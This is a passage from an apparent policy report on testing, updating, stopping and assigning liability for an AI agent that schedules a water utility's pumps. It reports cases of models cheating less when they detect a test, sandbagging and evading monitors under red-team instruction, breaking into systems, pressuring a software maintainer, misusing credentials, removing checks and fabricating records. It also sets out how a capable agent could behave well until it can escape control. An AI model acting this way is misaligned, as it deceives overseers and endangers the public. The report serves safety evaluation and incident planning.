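Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what it does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the clearest warning, from a small experiment it calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. When the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the line. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs with it and 57% without. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in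 most of the other environments built as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. A buyer who saw only the results from those traps would have thought the model far more honest than it was.

OpenAI found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study from November in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models performed on a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. How they interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8%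 when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, which made ignoring a warning look like the right answer.

So a utility can't correct a vendor's test score by subtracting a few points, because the error can go either way. It also can't rely on the model's answers to reveal the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose parameters are public. They used each model's internal activity to tell, better than chance, whether it was handling a test question or an ordinary one. Yet at least 93.9% of the answers to test questions contained no sign that the model had noticed the test, and the internal signal was a poor guide to which answers contained such a sign.

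Other research suggests that what a model writes about being tested has little influence on what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who added such remarks to models' reasoning or removed them and found at most small effects on the answers. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal activity did shift its behaviour, in different directions for different models. We think counting a model's remarks is therefore a weak measure, and a low count shouldn't reassure anyone.

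Anthropic also examines the internal workings of its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Heidari and colleagues mention another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

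*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers narrow their safety claims when a system may behave differently in tests than in use. A vendor would write "the agent respected its limits in simulated storms" rather than "the agent respects its limits". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already reflects much of this. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. A later revision adds that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings.

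The utility can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from its own records, with real station names and the usual missing readings. This won't always work. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations if a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers. The utility can also run the same task with and without telling the model that it is a test. If the results differ much, its other test results are less trustworthy.

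### The argument that some agents cannot be tested

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) discusses long-term planning agents, which are systems that prefer the plans they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. Such an agent has a reason to keep people from interfering with its goal or reward, and a sufficiently capable one might find a way to do so.

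Testing such an agent by giving it a real opportunity to escape human control is unsafe, because a failed test would itself be a disaster. Without a real opportunity, a capable agent may work out that it can't escape and behave well until it can, so passing the test wouldn't show that it is safe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them.

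Two test programmes in 2026 showed, on a smaller scale, that informative tests can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but a human reviewer refused the code.

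The argument has several weak points. Its first step assumes that an agent pursues a goal consistently over a long time, which language models may not do. It also sets no clear threshold for "sufficiently capable", so a regulator would need a measurable substitute, such as the computing power used in training. A ban would also give up whatever good such agents could do.

A more practical objection is that testers don't have to wait for bad behaviour to appear by itself. They can tell the model to attack and see whether the safeguards hold, without relying on the model's good intentions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The test exposed these weaknesses without harming anyone. The method assumes that the model tries its best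 when told to attack, and a model that was hiding its abilities might not.

Testers can also change a model's internal activity directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A utility that rents a commercial model over the internet can't do this, so it would have to depend on the developer or an outside laboratory.

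We think the argument is a strong warning about future systems, but it does not settle whether a utility may use today's agents to draft schedules. The utility can also avoid the conditions the argument describes. An agent that loses its access every evening, and whose reward does not depend on next year's electricity bill, has less reason to plan far ahead than one with a permanent goal and permanent access.

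### Trials in three stages

When the evidence about an agent is uncertain, the usual approach is to start using it where a failure would do no harm. Under graduated autonomy, the results of each stage have to justify moving to the next, so managers need to know what they can and can't learn from each stage.

In simulation, the agent plans for a computer model of the network. Engineers can test it on more storms in a month than the utility will see in decades, along with burst mains and stuck sensors, without its mistakes affecting customers. Simulation is the best stage for finding failures, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they will happen, because the model leaves out whatever its designers forgot, and the agent may recognise that the network is simulated and behave differently.

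In the second stage, which engineers call shadow running, the agent receives live readings and writes a schedule each day, but nobody loads it. Engineers compare the schedule with what the operators did and run it through the simulator to estimate what would have happened. Since the readings are real, the agent has fewer clues that this is a test. However, the tank levels it sees each morning result from the operators' decisions, so it never faces the consequences of its own. An agent whose schedules would leave the tanks slightly lower every day would look fine, because the operators refill them.

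Shadow running also produces evidence slowly. Even if none of 90 drafts is bad, the upper bound on the rate of bad drafts is still 3 in 90, or one a month. The managers can learn more from the same 90 days by also counting near misses, such as drafts that the fixed checks would have rejected or that an operator had to change for safety reasons. Near misses are more common than failures, so a trend shows up sooner.

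In the third stage, the agent's schedules affect real pumps at a few stations. At the water utility, operators could load its drafts for three stations with large tanks, in a season without storms, with the float switches as a backup. A year of this would give 1,095 station-days, too few to show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 365. This stage is meant to reveal problems that the earlier stages couldn't, such as pumps that start more slowly than the simulator assumed, or operators who stop checking the drafts after a month.

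For each stage, the managers should decide in advance what counts as a failure, how many failures they will accept and what sends the agent back a stage. They should also score the operators' own schedules for the same days. Without that comparison, they might reject an agent for a mistake that the operators make twice as often.

Developers must also choose between kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for bad behaviour, and discusses the limits of each. Infobae reports that the audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Audits are the method most likely to find such behaviour, so a vendor should supply their results as well as scores from fixed tests.

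### What a model update does to the evidence

All of these trials test one version of the model. When the vendor replaces it, the count of failure-free trials strictly goes back to zero, because nobody has tried the new version on this network. The change in version number doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have consecutive version numbers, but the line about the benchmark had almost no effect on one, while the other cheated about a fifth as often.

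Frequent updates therefore limit what live trials can show. If the vendor updates the model every 90 days, 40 stations can supply at most 3,600 station-days per version. Even if these were all independent and free of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 1,200. The utility could never reach 1 in 10,000 this way, however many years it ran the agent.

NERC's CIP-010 standard measures configuration changes against a recorded baseline that includes a system's operating system, installed software and open network ports. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* points out that a vendor's model update can alter how a tool behaves without changing anything in that baseline. The product's name stays the same after such an update, and nobody at the utility files a change request.

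In October 2026, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reported growing use of AI tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot inside the networks that these standards protect, though their report creates no new rule. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, suggests reopening an approval after changes such as a new model version, new permissions, a new data connection, a feature that the vendor switches on, or a change to the points where people approve actions. For a new model version, the utility should keep the model's exact identifier and date, the release notes, its own test results, and its decision on whether to go back to the old version.

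The water utility's managers could put the same list in their contract. They should require the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version running until the utility has tested the new one. Old versions don't stay available forever, and the new one may fix a security flaw, so the utility needs tests it can repeat within days. The table shows what it would have to redo.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence | After a model update |
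|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach a pump controller | An engineer tries forbidden commands from the agent's account | Still valid if accounts, tools and network are unchanged; repeat as a quick check |
| The pump restarts at 3.25 metres | About 300 failure-free tests of the float switches | Still valid |
| The loading software rejects unsafe schedules | Engineers feed it schedules they know to be unsafe | Still valid |
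| Operators catch the faults that the checks miss | Results from planted errors | Doubtful, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| The agent's drafts are as safe as the operators' | Simulated storms, past days and 90 days of shadow running | No longer valid; repeat the simulations and past days at once, then a shorter shadow run |

The first three claims don't depend on the model, and they protect against the worst outcomes, so the managers could reasonably approve the drafting agent after about three months of shadow running, even though its failure rate would remain uncertain. Under the vendor's original proposal, the agent would command the pumps, so the first claim would no longer hold and the operators' check would be gone. The float switches would still protect the tanks, but the utility would depend on the agent's good behaviour to avoid pressure surges and burst mains,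 and would have to gather evidence of that behaviour again after every update.

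## Stopping an agent, working without it and answering for harm

An office that stops a report-writing agent is left with an unfinished report, but the water utility has to keep supplying 500,000 customers while it stops its agent, and its equipment may be halfway through an operation. The utility could also lose the agent when nothing is wrong with it. In June 2026, export controls cut off two Anthropic models. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call.

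### What keeps going after the agent stops

Suppose the agent controls the pumps, as the vendor first proposed. Operators often start a large pump against a closed valve and then open the valve slowly, so that the water speeds up gradually. If someone shuts down the agent between those two steps, the pump keeps running against the closed valve and overheats. Cutting the power to every pump at once could be worse, because the sudden stop can burst a main.

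The danger is easier to miss with an agent that only drafts schedules. Once an operator has loaded tomorrow's schedule, the pumps follow it even if the agent has been stopped, so somebody has to withdraw the schedule as well.

Sub-agents and any programs the main agent has scheduled may keep running after it stops. Its keys also stay valid until someone cancels them, and the utility can't cancel all of them itself. A specialist at the security company BeyondTrust, in a sponsored BleepingComputer article that Lebanon24 summarises, points out that only the company that issued a key can cancel it, and that the account holder who must request this may not know the key has leaked. His example is OpenCode, a coding service that exposed some users' keys to outside AI providers in October 2026. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

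### The order of action

The utility should decide the order in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

Operators should first block the agent's commands at the gateway that passes them to the pump controllers. This also blocks commands from its sub-agents and leftover programs. The block is safe only if each controller can finish an operation by itself. For example, a controller that has received the command "close this valve over ten minutes" can complete the job after the block. Engineers shouldn't let the agent close a valve by sending a small movement every second, because a block would leave the valve partly closed.

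Next, staff revoke the agent's credentials. They shouldn't do this first, because some systems keep accepting a temporary login until it expires, and the agent could send many commands in the meantime.

The equipment then has to reach a safe state, a condition in which it can be left without causing harm while staff deal with the fault. Switching it off is often the wrong choice. If the chlorine pump stops while the main pumps run, customers receive untreated water. For the utility's main pumps, the safe state is probably one in which the running pumps stay on and control returns to the stations' local controllers.

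The operators who take over need to know what the agent last did, which operations are unfinished and which readings they can trust. The harness should produce this list from its log, because the agent's account may contain the mistake that led to the shutdown.

Before engineers wipe the agent's computer and reinstall everything, they should copy the agent's logs, notes and settings, and record the exact model version. The copy should include rejected commands, which can show what the agent was trying to do. According to Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, the US government's October 2026 guidance on such incidents also recommends that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with models from a different family than the original. A model from the same family might misread the evidence in the same way.

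Before a restart, the same guidance recommends rebuilding from verified copies, testing the monitors and shutdown mechanism, and checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A language model may behave differently the second time, so rerunning the agent without incident is little proof that the controls work. The utility should instead send the recorded commands to the new controls and check whether the commands are rejected.

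### Deciding when to stop it

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American guidance also calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. Such a policy is easy to accept for the drafting agent, because the operators can write one day's schedule themselves. An agent that commands the pumps is harder to stop on suspicion, because a needless handover during a storm adds work when the staff are busiest.

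*AI-IRS*, a framework from Japan's AI Safety Institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If the utility can see that only the forecasting tool misbehaved, it can disable that tool and keep the rest running.

The guidance also recommends automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. This is sensible in a laboratory, but if 20 utilities used the same agent to command their pumps, a fault at one could trigger a pause at all of them, making the precaution itself a common-cause failure. Each utility should be able to fall back to its own controllers before it accepts automatic pauses from a vendor.

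### Six hours of water

How fast the utility must act depends on how much water it has stored. Suppose its tanks hold six hours of supply, not counting the water reserved for fires, and a bad command stops all 40 stations at midnight. The automatic restart fails, so a two-person crew must start each station by hand, which takes half an hour including the drive. The table compares a night when the utility has eight crews and a good alarm with one when it has four crews and a poor alarm.

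| Step | Eight crews, pump alarm | Four crews, tank alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operators notice | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| They block the agent and revoke its credentials | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Crews arrive and get instructions | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Crews start the stations | 2 hours 30 minutes (5 each) | 5 hours (10 each) |
| Total | 4 hours 15 minutes | 8 hours 45 minutes |

The eight crews finish with 1 hour 45 minutes to spare. On the second night, the four crews have only 16 stations running when the six hours end. An alarm after 30 minutes would reduce that night's total to 7 hours 15 minutes, and doubling the crews would reduce it to 6 hours 15 minutes, so neither change alone would be enough.

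The calculation also assumes that the tanks were full at midnight. If the agent had let them fall to half, the utility would have three hours, and even the eight crews would finish too late. They need

$$\frac{4.25}{6} \approx 71\%$$

of the stored supply to be there when the pumps stop. The managers have to give up some of the electricity savings to keep this margin. They could accept a lower level if they knew which stations mattered most. Suppose 20 stations can supply the hospitals and keep a basic service going elsewhere. Eight crews could start those in an hour and a half, which brings the total down to 3 hours 15 minutes.

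### Running in isolation for weeks or months

One night without the agent is easier to manage than a long conflict. Through its CI Fortify initiative, CISA asks operators to prepare to run their OT in isolation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the initiative assumes a conflict in which outside connections are unreliable and attackers already have some access to the OT network. Operators should be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months". The Australian government's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of three months.

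An agent whose model runs on a vendor's computers would stop working as soon as the utility cut the link. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, tells operators to plan for losing vendor support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools all at once. The utility could run a smaller model on its own machines, but that might not solve the problem. A security specialist wrote in POWER that CISA warns operators may need licensing servers and business network connections to restore their systems.

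WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from the water industry's security information centre, suggests practical steps:

- map every connection into the OT network, including vendors' remote access;
- remove any dependence on office systems that would make isolation fail;
- test a plan that isolates the network in stages;
- keep a printed copy of that plan.

An agent adds to the first two of these. If operators get used to reading its summary of the weather and repair notes, the control room then depends on an office system, even though the agent can't operate a pump.

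The eight crews who can restart the network in a night could not easily run it by hand for three months. If each station needed two half-hour visits a day, the work would take 40 crew-hours a day, or 80 person-hours with two people in each crew. That would require ten people working eight-hour shifts every day, and 14 on the payroll if each works five days a week. Long isolation is only practical if the simple local controllers keep working, so the utility should maintain them even if an agent or an optimiser makes them look obsolete.

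### Manual skills that nobody uses

CISA wants operators to rehearse restoring systems and switching to manual operation, SecurityWeek reports. Manual operation worked in Ukraine in 2015, after intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews who still knew how to run the grid manually drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

The closest evidence on skills that people rarely use comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and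 recognising failed instruments.

The study had only 16 participants, and its result may not carry over from cockpits to control rooms. If it does, the utility's crews will remember how to start a pump, but the operators may struggle to work out which pumps to start, and in what order, when half the readings are missing. A drill should therefore make the operators draw up the list of stations to restart, since reading it out to them would test the wrong skill.

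A drill also replaces the managers' guesses with measurements. The eight crews have 4 hours 15 minutes left once they are ready to leave, so the plan works only if each station takes less than 51 minutes. If a night drill shows that crews need an hour per station, because keys are missing or nobody has turned a valve in years, the managers learn this without cutting off anybody's water.

### The October 2026 practices

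The most detailed official guidance on responding to an agent's own misbehaviour is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. It uses the US executive branch's official term for artificial intelligence, "super intelligence" (SI), which doesn't imply abilities above human level. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The last column shows how the water utility could apply them.

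| Stage | Practices | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Test the command block and hold a night drill |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Plant a fake controller login that no legitimate task would use |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Copy the agent's files before rebuilding its computer |
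| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Send the recorded commands to the new controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Keep a printed list of whom to call |

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The limits can be implicit, so an agent could cause a control incident by breaching one that nobody had written down. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system. Green notes that the agencies' examples include moving physical equipment in unauthorised ways.

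Under this definition, an event is a control incident if the agent breaks a limit, even if no damage results. If the utility's agent drained the tanks within its permitted range and a fire then broke out, the result could be terrible, but it wouldn't be a control incident. The utility should therefore investigate harmful outcomes as well as broken limits. MeriTalk reports that NIST may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm to its standard guide on incident response, but NIST has set no deadline.

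The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that didn't become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues that organisations should report near-misses in a common format covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and its effects. Water utilities could then learn from a blocked command at another utility, perhaps before anyone loses service.

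### Prompt injection and the victims

The definition excludes actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. The BeyondTrust specialist objects that this distinction is hard to apply during an incident, when nobody yet knows why the agent acted. The investigator has only an account, its permissions and a list of actions. The specialist works for a company that sells identity security, but his objection is sound. The agencies have a reason for the distinction, because better training might fix an agent's own bad choices but wouldn't remove an attacker from the network. The utility can take the same steps in both cases during the first hour and leave the cause for the investigation to determine.

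Another criticism is that the guidance mainly helps the organisation running the agent. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. That seems to overstate the problem with the practices themselves. According to Green, they include notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with the people responding there. But the practices are voluntary, so victims can't enforce them, and a victim who doesn't know about the intrusion can't ask for the transcript.

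Parnes is also the only source we found for two reported delays: 84 days before notification in the Australian Medicare case, and 72 days before anyone detected the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. We could not confirm either figure from a primary source, so neither should be the basis for a policy.

Delays of that length would still be useful for testing whether the utility keeps its logs long enough. A utility that deletes logs after 60 days would have no record of the intrusion if it learned 84 days later that another company's agent had entered its network. If it kept logs for 90 days, it would have six days to save the record of the first day. Keeping logs for at least a year seems prudent, though some will contain personal data. Participants in the NIST workshop that MeriTalk describes raised the same conflict between preserving evidence and protecting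 sensitive information.

Mandatory reports might not reach victims either. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June, would require certain AI developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure operators to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, once its final rules take effect. It is unclear how that law would treat an agent that misused access the operator had given it, because its definition of an incident refers to acts "without lawful authority".

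### The AI Kill Switch Act

A US government order could one day shut down the model behind a utility's agent. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so in an emergency. According to Anadolu Agency, the bill would not give the government its own switch or direct access to developers' servers.

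It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover the water utility or a small vendor that sold the utility an agent built on someone else's model. Because the cost test uses current prices, a system could lose coverage as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved, a system developed with $150 million of computing power would count as $75 million. CISA, acting for DHS, would update the definitions every year and could correct this then.

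DHS could issue an order after any of four kinds of event outside structured testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

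The last of these requires no damage, so a pump agent's disobedience at one utility might be enough. But the break-in at Hugging Face that prompted the bill began in an internal evaluation, so the testing exception might have excluded it.

The bill describes graduated measures: slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, and shutting it down. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. But the duty to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure appears only in the part about writing the general rules, not in the part on emergency orders. Congress could fix this by requiring DHS to consider, before each order, which essential services use the model.

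A utility would also get no warning. The company would have to notify users "to the extent practicable" after receiving the order. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day, so the company would have little reason to wait while a utility found another way to run its pumps. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about continuity for businesses.

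Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu, its sponsor, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. Even if the bill passed, it could do little about a model that a utility had downloaded and ran on its own machines, because the developer couldn't switch that copy off.

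### Who answers for the harm

If an agent leaves a district without water, customers will probably turn first to the utility, since it supplies them and chose the agent. The utility can't expect to escape liability by blaming the software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and made the airline pay. Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

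The utility may then try to recover its loss from the supplier that built the agent, or from the developer of the model. How much it recovers depends largely on the contract. Suppose a fire that breaks out while the tanks are empty costs the utility $5 million, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee of $100,000. The utility would bear 98% of the loss even if the supplier were entirely at fault. The utility may have no contract with the developer.

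The law is less settled on claims without a contract. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and courts have little experience of what reasonable care means for an agent that chooses its own methods. Green, a lawyer, predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for reasonableness even though they are voluntary.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have yet to decide when an agent's unexpected choice counts as a defect. Only individuals can claim under it, so a utility couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

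The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over the negligence of federal employees, but an AI agent isn't an employee. A claimant would have to show that an official was careless in choosing or supervising the agent. The government could reply that using it was a policy choice, and the Act generally doesn't allow claims over policy choices.

Blame can also fall on whoever was on shift. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The water utility's operators would be in a similar position if managers gave them one minute to review each proposal and then blamed them for missing a harmful one.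 The manager who sets the staffing and signs the agent's permissions should be named as the person accountable for both.

The contract should settle as much of this as possible before the agent starts work. It should let the control room stop the agent without the supplier's consent and oblige the supplier to report any control incident involving the same model within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. It should specify who keeps which records, who pays if a government order or a supplier's decision removes the model, and how much each company owes if its part fails. To apply those terms, the companies need logs with synchronised clocks and the exact version of every draft that an operator approved. If the log shows only that "the control room" loaded a schedule at 3:10 p.m., nobody can tell whether the operator changed the agent's draft or accepted it as written.
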